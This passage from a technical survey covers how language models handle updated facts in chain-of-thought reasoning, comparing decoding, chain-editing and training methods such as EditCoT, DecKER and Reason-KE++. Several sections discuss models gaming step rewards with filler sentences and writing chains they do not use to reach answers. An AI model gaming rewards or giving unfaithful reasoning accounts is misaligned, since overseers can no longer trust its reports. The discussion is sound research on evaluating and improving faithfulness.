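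The method also depends on models reasoning from the edited facts they are given. Zaman and Srivastava mainly put the edits in the prompt, so a model could have accepted an edit and still reasoned from facts learned in training. In that case, neither explanation would describe its reasoning. To check for this, they measured whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each model than the other one. It nearly always was for simple facts, but less than half the time on a task about capital cities. The grades would be more convincing if they covered only edits that a model had also used correctly on separate questions.

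### What an overseer can infer from an inconsistency

If a model's chain of thought uses the new information but its answer is outdated, the stated reasoning doesn't support the answer. An overseer then has enough reason to stop an automated system from acting on the answer, but can't conclude that the model concealed its real reasons, because a slip in the last line would produce the same text. Asking the model to explain the mismatch doesn't settle this, because it is just as uncertain how the model produced the explanation.

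If the chain itself is outdated, the overseer should check the answer even when it looks right, since it may be right only by coincidence. To find out whether correcting the chain would help, the overseer can replace the outdated step, have the model continue several times from the corrected step and several times from the original, and compare the answers. If the answer changes to the one the correction implies, the correction works. This doesn't prove that the outdated step caused the original answer, because a model may respond differently to an edited step than to one it wrote itself.

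A consistent chain is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than an inconsistent one, because a model can copy an answer from the prompt and write a correct chain alongside it. How much a model relies on its chain also varies with the model and the problem, so tests on school maths are a poor guide to how far to trust its chains on harder problems.

A pattern across many cases can be stronger evidence than any single chain. If a model's wrong answers keep matching the answers that the old facts would give, those facts are probably still influencing it, even when every chain states the new ones.

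## Repairing a chain at answer time

A developer can try to correct outdated reasoning while the model is answering, without retraining it. Decoding methods change how the model chooses each token, while chain-editing methods rewrite the chain of thought before the model gives its final answer. Decoding methods suit a model that has overlooked an update, but many of the chains described so far state the update and then mishandle it.

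### Giving the context more weight

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2023) introduced context-aware decoding for models that answer from memory despite having a newer document. In the paper's example, LLaMA was asked how many World Cups Argentina had won and answered "Two", even though its document listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022.

The method runs the model twice for every token. One run sees the supplied context c, the question x and the text written so far, y. The other sees only x and y. Each run gives every possible next token v a score (a logit), and the method combines the two:

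combined score(v) = (1 + α) × score(v | c, x, y) − α × score(v | x, y)

A softmax then turns the combined scores into probabilities. This method raises the probability of tokens that the context makes more likely and lowers that of tokens the model would have favoured anyway. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

Suppose a model is about to name John Farrell's employer. It favours the Red Sox over FC Groningen by 2 to 1 with the context and by 50 to 1 without it. With α = 1, the odds of FC Groningen against the Red Sox become (1/2)² ÷ (1/50) = 12.5, so the model names the new club.

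This worked well on models that paid little attention to context. On NQ-Swap, where documents contain a random wrong name in place of the real answer, LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. The rate for FLAN-T5 11B, which had learned to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. The second run also doubles the computation (*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, 2025).

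Context-aware decoding has little effect once the model has written the update down, because the runs with and without the context both include the text written so far. Suppose the chain states "FC Groningen employs Farrell. His team plays" and the model gives baseball 3 to 1 odds over football. The context contains only the new employer, which the chain has already stated, so removing the context should leave the odds at about 3 to 1. Squaring the odds with the context and dividing by the odds without it then gives 3² ÷ 3 = 3, the same as before. Shi and colleagues note in a footnote that the method changes nothing when the context doesn't affect the next token.

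The method might even encourage disputes. The phrase "but that is a mistake" fits only when the context contains something to correct, so subtracting the run without context could make those words more likely. Shi and colleagues tested summaries and short answers, which don't show whether this happens in chains of thought. Wang and colleagues didn't measure it either, because the experiments behind their 2024 claim about reasoning-path conflicts didn't include contrastive decoding. Redirecting attention, as Guo and colleagues did, has a similar limit if the model is already using the new value.

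Stronger weighting can also damage answers that were already right. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, describe the whole family of such methods with one number, τ:

p(v) ∝ p(v without context)^(1 − τ) × p(v with context)^τ

Ordinary decoding has τ = 1, and context-aware decoding with α = 1 has τ = 2. A τ below 1 makes the model rely more on its memory than it does in ordinary decoding. On ordinary questions with correct documents, context-aware decoding lowered Llama-3-8B's exact-match accuracy from 31.6% to 14.8%.

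Much of this damage affects the form of the answer. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama-3-8B with τ = 2 copied a whole sentence from the context instead of answering "Sudan". Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Exact matching marks both answers wrong. In a long chain, the method would have many more chances to cut off or extend a sentence.

Jiang and colleagues propose Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which chooses τ separately for each token. ARR compares the highest probability in each run and strengthens the context if the run with context has the higher value. Otherwise, it moves towards memory. The table shows exact-match accuracy in per cent.

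| Model | Decoding | Memory wrong, context right | Memory right, context wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Context-aware | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Context-aware | 25.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 |

ARR helped models resist false context, but in three of the four models it was 2 to 4 points worse than ordinary decoding at accepting a correction. It is also poorly suited to outdated facts, because a model can be highly confident in a fact that was true during its training, and ARR treats that confidence as a reason to keep the fact. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses similar signals, measuring how much the context changes the next-token probabilities and how clearly the top token leads the second. All these methods need the model's output probabilities,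 which many commercial services don't provide.

### Checking the facts in a chain

Chain editing was first used to correct ordinary factual errors. *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) sampled five chains from GPT-3 for each question and edited one only when no answer had a majority. For each sentence in that chain, the model wrote a question to check it, searched for evidence and wrote a replacement. It then answered again from the edited chain.

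The checking question matters because searching for a false claim tends to return pages about the wrong subject. If a chain gives John Kennedy as the president born on 4 August 1961, the model should ask who was born on that date, not when Kennedy was born. With Google search, exact-match accuracy rose from 31.2% to 37.7% on a difficult set of HotpotQA questions. It reached 56.8% when the evidence came from the few paragraphs supplied with each question, so difficulty finding the right evidence limited the method more than difficulty editing did.

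Zhao and colleagues observed that the logic of a chain was usually intact even when its facts were wrong, so they kept the logic and replaced the facts. This suits a chain with one false sentence, but it can't repair a method that no longer applies, and it may miss a consequence of the outdated fact. In the Farrell chain, the second sentence, "The Red Sox play baseball", is true, so a checking question could confirm it even though the Red Sox no longer belong in the chain.

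Disagreement between samples is also a poor sign of outdated knowledge. If a model has firmly learned that Farrell works for the Red Sox, it will give the same answer in all five samples. Wang and colleagues found that the disagreement test triggered an edit on only 37% of *MQuAKE* questions, compared with 95% for their own conflict detector. But every question in that dataset involves at least one update, so a detector that always reported a conflict would reach 100%. The result shows that their detector rarely misses a question, but it doesn't measure false alarms.

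### Rewriting the chain with EditCoT

EditCoT, the method in the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, combines the original model with an editor, a copy of the model trained to rewrite chains. On the Farrell question, it works as follows:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the question directly, then writes a chain to support its answer. The chain names Farrell as manager of the Boston Red Sox and gives their sport as baseball.
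2. **Search.** The program uses each line of the chain to search a store of updates. The first line finds the update that moves Farrell to FC Groningen.
3. **Classify.** The original model decides whether the update contradicts the chain, supports it or is unrelated. Here it contradicts the chain.
4. **Rewrite.** The editor receives the question, the old chain and the update, and writes a complete new chain. Farrell now manages FC Groningen, and the club plays association football.
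5. **Repeat.** The program searches again with the new chain, until it finds no more conflicts or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
6. **Answer.** The original model answers from the final chain.

The update mentions only the club, so the editor used stored knowledge to correct the sport in step 4. Rewriting the whole chain therefore lets the editor correct both an outdated fact and a conclusion drawn from it.

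The method should have stopped there, before the second rewrite that moved Farrell to AGOVV Apeldoorn. It had retrieved an unrelated update for the line about FC Groningen's sport, and the model had classified that update as a contradiction. Retrieval and classification both had to fail, which is why Wang and colleagues rarely saw this error. But nothing in the method would have caught it afterwards. The prompt for the final answer tells the model not to analyse whether the new chain is correct, which keeps it from disputing true updates but also from noticing bad rewrites. A simple safeguard would be to require that the subject of an update already appear in the chain, which AGOVV Apeldoorn did not.

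More often, EditCoT failed because the first chain was poor. One question asks for the country of origin of the sport played by NK Nafta Lendava, a Slovenian football club. An update changes football's country of origin from England to Hong Kong. In its chain, the model correctly identified the sport but then gave the country where the club is located. The chain did not include where football began, so the search found no update and EditCoT left the chain unchanged.

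Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to the original model's limited reasoning, but the order of step 1 may also contribute. They have the model answer before writing the chain because they want a complete chain more than a correct answer. A model that guesses "Slovenia" will then tend to write a chain that leads to Slovenia. This first chain also can't be evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the answer came before it. This matters less for the repair, since the final answer comes from the rewritten chain.

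A line can also miss an update because it combines more than one fact. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* calls this edit skipping and attributes it partly to a mismatch between the size of a model's reasoning steps and the size of the stored facts. For example, a line stating that Tim Cook is the chief executive of iOS 9's developer combines two facts, so a search with that line may miss an update about who developed iOS 9. The paper's method, IRAKE, uses the stored updates and previously edited questions to guide how the model divides a new question.

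Anyone implementing EditCoT should also check how its loop ends, because the published pseudocode could miss a conflict later in the chain. It stops searching at the first line that returns any update, and if that update doesn't conflict, the whole process ends. In the Farrell case the program did search with the second line, so the actual code may be more thorough.

### Training the editor on a few hundred examples

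Wang and colleagues generated the editor's training data automatically, using only the questions from HotpotQA. For each question, the model wrote a chain using five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. The program then cut this chain before each step in turn and had the model continue without the paragraphs.

This produced pairs of chains that start the same way and then diverge. The researchers kept a pair if the chains gave different answers and contradicted each other at the step where they diverged. The model rewrote that step of the retrieved chain as a standalone fact. Each training example has the question, the chain from memory and the fact as input, and the retrieved chain as the target.

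This process yielded 459 examples for Llama-3-8B and 316 for Qwen2.5-14B from 14,810 questions. The researchers trained each editor for one pass over 80% of its examples. Even fewer examples might be enough, since on a sample of 300 test questions, the Qwen editor scored 39.0% after training on 50 examples and 40.3% after training on all 316, a difference of four questions.

The editor's advantage doesn't seem to come from learning HotpotQA facts. Training Llama-3-8B on the same reasoning, presented as ordinary questions and answers, hardly helped two other editing methods. MeLLo rose from 10.0% to 12.6%, and PokeMQA fell from 26.1% to 24.8%.

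### What EditCoT's scores measure

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on the 3,000-question sample of *MQuAKE*, or on 300 of those questions for GPT-4o.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 9.7 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| MeLLo | 10.0 | 5.8 | 15.0 |
| PokeMQA | 26.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| EditCoT | 35.4 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| RAE | 54.1 | 26.9 | 59.7 |

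RAE builds a graph of linked facts, applies the updates to it and searches it for a path that answers the question. This suits *MQuAKE*, whose questions follow paths through such a graph. RAE took more than 20 seconds per question, and Wang and colleagues couldn't apply it to their other two datasets, which don't consist of simple linked facts. EditCoT is less accurate than RAE on *MQuAKE* with two of the three models, but it works with updates written as ordinary sentences.

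Some of EditCoT's large gain over plain retrieval must come from finding updates that plain retrieval misses, so the gain doesn't establish that EditCoT repairs reasoning. Plain retrieval searches once, using the words of the question. One question asks for the capital of the country where the chief executive of iOS 9's developer holds citizenship. The answer depends on three updates, and the last concerns the capital of South Korea, a country the question doesn't mention. A single search will probably miss that update, while EditCoT can find it once South Korea appears in the chain.

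Results on DUNE, a dataset of edits in ordinary language, support this explanation. On its questions about new information, plain retrieval already scored 89.2% with Llama-3-8B and 96.8% with Qwen2.5-14B. EditCoT scored slightly higher with Llama (91.3%) but lower with Qwen (93.8%). A fairer test of the repair would give both methods exactly the right updates in the prompt.

The scoring is also generous. *MQuAKE* words each question in three ways, and a method passes if it answers any of them correctly. EditCoT's 35.4% could therefore mean it answered between 11.8% and 35.4% of the individual wordings correctly. If the three attempts succeeded independently, the rate would be about 13.5%, since 1 − 0.865³ ≈ 0.35. Faulty answer keys, however, lower the scores. Other questions' edits make a third of the keys wrong, so a method that applied every edit perfectly would score only about 67%.

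Removing parts of EditCoT gives better evidence that each part contributes. The results are percentages on the 300-question sample and on multiple-choice questions from LeKUBE, a set of updates to Chinese law.

| Version | Llama-3-8B, *MQuAKE* | Qwen2.5-14B, *MQuAKE* | Qwen2.5-14B, law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.3 | 40.3 | 58.3 |
| No conflict detection | 32.3 | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Untrained editor | 29.7 | 26.7 | 52.2 |

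Without conflict detection, the editor rewrites the chain to fit whatever the search returns. An untrained editor is the original model with an instruction, and it often fails to use the update properly. The drops range from 6 to 14 points, large enough to suggest that both parts matter despite the small samples.

Wang and colleagues also asked Llama-3-8B questions that none of the stored updates affected. Its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.7% with EditCoT and to 34.3% with plain retrieval. The 95% detection rate does not reflect EditCoT's drop in accuracy, which would apply to most of the questions a developer's users ask if they rarely ask about updated facts.

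### Planning before filling in the facts with DecKER

EditCoT shows the model an update while it is working out what to do, and the update can disrupt the plan. DecKER, the method in the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, separates the two jobs. The model first writes a plan in which every name that isn't in the question is a blank, along with the type of thing that belongs there. For the Farrell question, the plan would be:

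- John Farrell's employer is X (a sports club).
- X plays Y (a sport).

The program fills the blanks in order. It searches the updates with the first line, leaving out the blank, and then has to decide whether the best result really applies. Two conditions help it decide:

S₁ > 1.5 and S₁ − S₂ > 0.1

Here S₁ and S₂ are the similarity scores of the best and second-best results. If both conditions hold, the program uses the update, and if neither holds, it ignores it. With scores of 1.7 and 1.4, it would accept the best result. With 1.6 and 1.55, the best result is similar enough but hardly better than the next, so the program leaves the decision to the language model. The thresholds are specific to one search model, so a developer using another would have to choose new ones.

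When an update applies, the program writes the new value into the blank. It replaces X with FC Groningen everywhere in the plan, and the language model cannot override it. If no update applies, the model fills the blank from stored knowledge. To fill Y, it is given only the type and the line about FC Groningen, with no mention of Farrell, so his old link with baseball is unlikely to interfere.

The basic version uses one plan. A second version samples six plans and keeps the three that the model generated with the least uncertainty, measured as the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. It fills in the blanks in those three, asks the model whether each name fits its blank's type, and uses the plan with the most matches. This check would reject a city in the blank for a sport, but it would accept baseball, even though that answer is wrong, because baseball is a sport.

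Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The counterfactual column uses a later version of the *MQuAKE* sample. RippleEdits is another dataset of questions about the consequences of edits.

| Method | *MQuAKE*, counterfactual | *MQuAKE*, real changes | RippleEdits, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditCoT | 36.0 | 74.6 | 31.6 |
| RAE | 54.3 | 50.9 | 20.6 |
| DecKER, one plan | 57.8 | 80.9 | 46.6 |
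| DecKER, six plans | 59.0 | 81.3 | 47.4 |

DecKER's advantage over EditCoT is largest on invented edits. On real changes, DecKER leads by 6 to 7 points with this model, but on Qwen2.5-7B EditCoT scored 74.5%, higher than DecKER with one plan (67.7%) or six (70.8%). One likely reason is that EditCoT searches only 96 updates for real changes, compared with 2,764 for invented edits, so it has fewer chances to retrieve the wrong one.

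For this comparison, the researchers stopped RAE from looking up unedited facts in Wikidata, because no other method could do so. RAE still scored 54.3%, almost the same as in the 2024 paper. The models and dataset versions differ, but the similar scores suggest that RAE does well on these questions mainly because it follows a fixed path through a graph, and less because it is given the unedited facts.

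Choosing among several plans helped most when a single plan was unreliable. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 42.1% with one plan to 49.8% with six. Picking one of the six at random gave 47.1%, so the selection accounts for only 2.7 of the 7.7 points gained. On Llama-3.1-8B, picking at random was worse than using the single plan.

### Which faults each method can repair

DecKER is well suited to updates that change a value but not the reasoning steps. It prevents the model from disputing the update in the chain and makes each later step depend on the new value. It also prevents the model from stopping partway or departing from its plan, the problem Wang and colleagues found in earlier methods.

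The fixed plan fails when an update changes the steps needed. For example, DecKER plans to find Farrell's employer and then the employer's sport. If the update is that Farrell coaches FC Groningen's basketball team, DecKER still follows this plan and answers "association football". Sampling more plans won't reliably help, because the model writes all of them without access to the update.

EditCoT's editor receives the update and rewrites the whole chain, so it could add the missing step. Whether it would is unknown, because its *MQuAKE* scores come from questions where the steps stay the same. The freedom to rewrite everything also allowed it to move Farrell to the wrong club. Altered problems such as the infertile rabbits pose a further difficulty, because the editor starts from a chain that uses the old method, and the altered condition is in the question rather than in a store of updates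 that the program can search.

Both papers score only answers, which can hide a bad chain or make an acceptable one seem like a lucky guess. On the iOS 9 question, EditCoT reached the right city with a chain stating that the chief executive of iOS 9's developer is Steve Jobs, without naming NeXT, the developer according to the update. Wang and colleagues note that this doesn't match the expected reasoning, but the line combines two steps and is consistent with the updates. *PokeMQA*'s exact-path score would reject the chain, while a score based only on the answer accepts it without examining the reasoning. Checking whether the chain contradicts any update would be more informative than either score.

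### Later methods and newer models

More recent research focuses on errors that spread between reasoning steps. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (AAAI 2026) argues that an early mistake in a single chain affects everything after it, so its method, Tree of Editing, explores a tree of reasoning steps instead. It also warns that models asked to detect conflicts tend to favour their existing knowledge. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Li, Tian and colleagues similarly criticise methods that work through a question in one direction and can't recover from a small search error. They add a critic to guide the reasoning. Both criticisms apply to DecKER, which never returns to a blank after filling it, and the warning about conflict detectors applies to EditCoT as well.

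Simpler approaches remain worth trying. *StepKE* (Lee, Jung and Lim) divides a question into single-fact questions and combines updates with stored knowledge along the way. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) proposes Selective Contextual Reasoning, which retrieves the most relevant updates, uses the model to check whether they bear on the question, and adds them to the prompt only if they do. It doesn't edit a chain. The paper reports that this method was more balanced than ten model-editing methods, but that comparison doesn't show how it would perform against EditCoT or DecKER.

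The scores for EditCoT and DecKER come from models released in 2024, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. Neither paper reports results for a reasoning model. Tests by Guo and colleagues showed that newer models are much better at using updates stated plainly in the prompt. On these models, a repair designed for Llama-3-8B could make answers worse. Running a separate search for every line would also be slow, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. Some providers hide the chain, so developers can't edit it.

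### Choosing and checking a repair

The cheapest repair is to discard the old chain and have the model reason again with the right updates in the prompt. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, this worked far better than telling the model to check its old chain. It also separates search problems from reasoning problems, so it makes a sensible starting point:

1. **Supply exactly the right updates by hand and start a new chain.** If the model now answers correctly, the fault was in the search or the old chain, and an editor is probably unnecessary. Improve the search, or restart the reasoning whenever an update arrives.
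2. **If the model still fails, read the chain and identify the fault.**
3. **Choose a repair for that fault**, using the table below.
4. **Compare the repaired chain with the original.** Every changed name should follow from an update that applies to the question or from an earlier change in the chain. This check would have caught the move to AGOVV Apeldoorn.
5. **Test the repair on questions it should leave alone.** Include questions unrelated to any update, and false updates that the model ought to reject. Report these results separately, because a good score on updated questions can hide damage elsewhere.
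6. **Score every wording of each question, and score the chain as well as the answer.** Include some problems where the update changes the steps and some where it changes only a value.

| Fault | Repair to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Update ignored | Repeat the update beside the question, or use context-aware decoding if the model's probabilities are available | The model also follows false context more readily |
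| Update disputed | Check the source, and if the update is true, insert it into a plan as DecKER does | The model can no longer object to a false update |
| Old consequence kept | Work out every later step again from the new value | A later step may depend on another update that the search missed |
| Method no longer fits | Have the model write a new plan with the update in view | The model may return to the familiar method |
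| Right chain, old answer | Generate the answer again from the chain, or calculate it with a tool | An error in the chain passes straight into the answer |

A system that receives both kinds of update needs to decide whether the steps still apply before it fills in any values. It can do this by having the model write a plan without the update and another with it. If the plans agree, the system can fill in the values as DecKER does. If they differ, the update may have changed the method or distracted the model from a method that still works. Neither EditCoT's conflict detector nor DecKER's thresholds can distinguish these two cases, so a person or a separate check has to decide which plan fits the question.

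## Training models to reason from supplied facts

EditCoT and DecKER correct a model's chain of thought without changing its weights. A developer with access to the weights can instead train the model to write a sound chain from the start. The input still supplies the new facts, so the training teaches the model how to use such facts in general, not the facts themselves.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. The reward can depend on the final answer, the format or the individual steps. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, says that rewards based on the final answer are widely used because they require few resources and the standards for a correct answer are clear.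 A simple rule can check the format. Scoring the steps is harder because it requires a reference chain or another model to judge them.

### Learning from worked examples

*Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes Reason-KE, a system trained with supervised learning to write a chain of thought in four parts: it acknowledges the supplied facts, decides which ones are relevant to the question, applies or ignores each, and reasons to an answer. DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct answers to 9,218 *MQuAKE* questions and wrote the example chains for them. About one example in ten also included irrelevant facts.

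The researchers trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the answers alone to find out whether the chains of thought mattered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 3,000-question sample of *MQuAKE*.

| Trained on | No irrelevant facts | Some | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part chains | 93.8 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Answers only | 92.0 | 50.6 | 38.4 |

The two versions of the model were almost equally accurate when there were no irrelevant facts. One of the supplied facts often contains the final answer, so a model can do well by learning which name to copy. Irrelevant facts add more names to choose from, and the answer-only version did much worse when they were included. A right answer on the test without irrelevant facts is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to reason from updates.

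In November 2025, Wu and colleagues argued that Reason-KE had learned to imitate the format of good reasoning while stored knowledge could still override an edit. Their example is the Volkswagen Caddy chain, in which Reason-KE put NASA's headquarters in Houston. All four parts of that chain are in order, so it shows that a well-formed chain can contain a false step. It doesn't show stored knowledge overriding an edit, because no edit concerned the headquarters.

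Supervised training does little to prevent such mistakes because it scores every token of the example, and most of those tokens belong to set phrases such as "the updated information states". Writing "Houston" instead of "Washington, D.C." makes the answer wrong but changes only a few tokens.

### Rewarding each step

Reason-KE++ starts with a short supervised stage, using 718 example chains from GPT-4o-mini. These chains acknowledge the update, split the question into sub-questions and answer them in order. Reinforcement learning follows. A response that breaks the required format gets a reward of −1. Any other response gets

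reward = α × process score + (1 − α) × outcome score

where α sets the balance between the two. The outcome score measures the overlap in words between the final answer and the correct one. The process score has three parts:

- **Hop score**: whether the number of sub-questions matches the number of steps in the reference chain.
- **Decomposition score**: how similar the sub-questions are in meaning to the reference ones, measured with embeddings.
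- **Sub-answer score**: the share of sub-questions that the model answers correctly.

The John Farrell question illustrates what these scores add. Suppose α is 0.5, the three parts of the process score count equally, and every chain contains the two correct sub-questions.

| Employer | Sport, and final answer | Answer-only reward | Process score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC Groningen | Association football | 1 | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 | 1.00 |
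| Ajax | Association football | 1 | (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83 | 0.92 |
| FC Groningen | Baseball | 0 | (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83 | 0.42 |

The second chain names the wrong club and reaches the right sport by luck. An answer-only reward gives it the same score as the first chain, and would give that score to a chain that skips the club altogether. The third chain gets no reward for using the update correctly in its first step. The combined reward gives more credit for naming the right club and some credit for a half-correct chain.

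### What the 19% measures

Wu and colleagues added the rewards one at a time, so each row below includes the rewards in the rows above it. The percentages are averages over tests with and without irrelevant facts.

| Training | Right answer | Right format | Right number of sub-questions | Right sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 81.90 | 84.93 | 21.13 | 14.13 |
| Answer reward | 94.72 | 73.50 | 19.00 | 16.33 |
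| Format check | 95.56 | 99.77 | 39.83 | 29.67 |
| Hop score | 95.43 | 99.97 | 90.17 | 78.23 |
| Sub-answer and decomposition scores | 95.48 | 100.00 | 94.93 | 87.17 |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points but lowered what the paper calls hop accuracy to 19.00%. The paper describes this as a collapse of reasoning and calls answer-only training a "deceptive trap".

"Collapse" is too strong a word, because hop accuracy was already 21.13% before any reinforcement learning. It also only measures whether the model wrote the expected number of sub-questions, so a model that sensibly combines two steps fails. The share of correct sub-answers rose slightly with the answer-only reward. It then jumped from 29.67% to 78.23% when training rewarded the right number of sub-questions, before any sub-answers were rewarded. Many of the earlier "wrong" sub-answers were therefore probably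 correct facts in chains that divided the question differently.

The supervised stage may explain the low starting point. The paper describes the stage's 718 examples as multi-hop questions in one place and as one-hop questions in another. If they were one-hop, the model would have had little practice splitting questions.

The step rewards made the chains match the reference much more closely, which makes them easier to check. But the step rewards added less than a percentage point to the accuracy already achieved with the answer reward, so the final accuracy of 95.48% is a poor measure of their value.

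*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that scores whether each step agrees with the supplied context, provides better evidence that answer-only rewards can make a chain of thought less faithful. Answer-only training made Qwen3-1.7B better at its tasks but lowered its step faithfulness from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge model and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both the answers and the steps, and it also did better than the answer-only reward on the 4B and 8B models. Neither judge was the model that supplied the reward, so the gain is less likely to come from fitting one model's way of scoring.

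Models can also exploit step rewards. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that a reward for faithful sentences led small models to write correct sentences that added nothing, so it introduced a penalty for repetition. Reason-KE++ avoids padding by fixing the number of steps, but it can do this only because every *MQuAKE* question comes with a reference chain, which ordinary user questions lack.

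All of these step rewards concern context faithfulness. Training for causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the chain, has been less successful. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when disturbing its chain changed its decision. This worked no better than rewarding accuracy alone, perhaps because the model could earn the reward by depending on whether any reasoning text was present, whatever it said. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that, with Qwen3-14B, rewards for correctness and faithfulness largely cancelled each other out when added together. A model trained like Reason-KE++ may therefore write a chain that fits the update perfectly without using that chain to reach its answer.

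### Whether the training carries over

There are several reasons to doubt that a score of 95.48% on *MQuAKE* predicts success elsewhere. One is that the training and test questions may overlap. Both Reason-KE systems were trained on the counterfactual part of *MQuAKE*. Wu and colleagues state that none of their 3,000 test questions appear in it, but those questions are generally a sample from that part. If the sets overlap, the scores partly measure memorization.

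The score is also suspiciously high for a dataset with known faults. In 672 of the 3,000 questions, every wording leaves out a link. Reason-KE++ got about 136 questions wrong, so it must have given the expected answer to at least about 536 of the faulty ones. It may have inferred the missing link from the supplied update, but it may also have learned patterns in the dataset.

Neither paper compares its system with the simplest alternative, a model given the same facts in its prompt without the extra training. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* Llama-2-13B-Chat, an older model, scored 86.3% on a version of the same questions when its prompt contained the relevant edits and ten worked examples. Reason-KE++ scored about 98% when given no irrelevant facts. Training probably helps, but much less than the comparison with other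 editing methods suggests.

Results on DUNE, the dataset of edits in ordinary language, are more encouraging. Reason-KE++ scored 91.0% on new information and 91.9% on science, compared with 84.0% and 81.2% for Reason-KE. But in the EditCoT experiments, which used different models, plain retrieval did about as well or better on DUNE's new information.

The best evidence of transfer comes from a model that takes images as well as text. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on invented edits about the subjects of pictures, first with 6,000 example chains and then with reinforcement learning. They tested it on a separate collection of news images and Wikipedia subjects. Given the right fact, the trained model answered 87.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for the untrained model. When the system had to find the fact itself, the scores were 69.8% and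 55.2%. The model had evidently learned something more general than the facts in its training set, although this test scored only answers and not chains.

On multi-hop questions where the picture contradicted the edit, the same model used the edited name as an intermediate step in 96.9% of its chains, but only 40.8% of its answers were correct. Most of its errors must therefore have come after that step.

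None of these experiments tests an update that changes the method. *MQuAKE* keeps the relations the same before and after every edit, so a model can plan its steps from the question alone and never check whether an update adds a step. If FC Groningen ran several teams, a model with this habit would still write two sub-questions when it needed three. The reward could handle such cases if a developer supplied a three-step reference chain, but the training set would need pairs of similar questions, one where the update changes only a value and one where it changes the steps. Without these pairs, training on the hop score may strengthen the habit of planning from the question alone, which fails on altered problems.

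### Judging one document at a time

A system that searches for information often receives documents that disagree, and some of them may be out of date. In December 2025, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to sort this out in writing before answering. The chain has a fixed order:

1. For each document, the model writes whether it supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, along with its key fact and a label for the quality of the source.
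2. It classifies the documents as a whole: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or refuses because the evidence is insufficient.

The clearest gain was in knowing when to refuse. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's refusals that were justified) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that it refused):

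F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that never refuses scores 0. Across three prompts of 40 to 1,965 words, the untrained models scored at most 0.429 and the trained ones at least 0.826. Prompting alone did worse. When asked to take notes on each document, untrained models refused none of the 128 unanswerable questions, and when given worked examples of reasoning, they refused 32 to 85.

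This gain may partly reflect a shortcut. All 128 unanswerable test questions derive from Trust-Align, an earlier dataset that also supplied unanswerable questions for training, so the models could have learned to recognize Trust-Align questions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found this kind of shortcut in models it trained on sufficient contexts from one source and insufficient contexts from another. The models decided whether to answer based on the source. Training on the same question with both kinds of context usually worked better.

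With the 40-word prompt, training on the reasoning chains beat training on answers alone on every measure. But the chains also contain labels for every document, which the answer-only model never saw, so this extra information may have helped as much as the practice in reasoning. Training on the chains also made the outputs about ten times longer.

When a question had a correct answer, the training did not consistently help models choose it. Their scores on these questions rose in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Mishra and colleagues also leave out conflicts between documents and a model's stored knowledge. Their models learned to judge whether the evidence is good enough. That skill would help a system recognise an outdated document, but it doesn't show that the system will give up an outdated belief of its own.

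### Writing the new fact into the weights

Another approach is to store the new fact in the model's weights. This needs no extra text in the prompt, but it works badly in models that reason at length. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?", so the edit had produced the intended next token. But the reasoning continued with "Wait, no" and ended with Clovis I as the answer.

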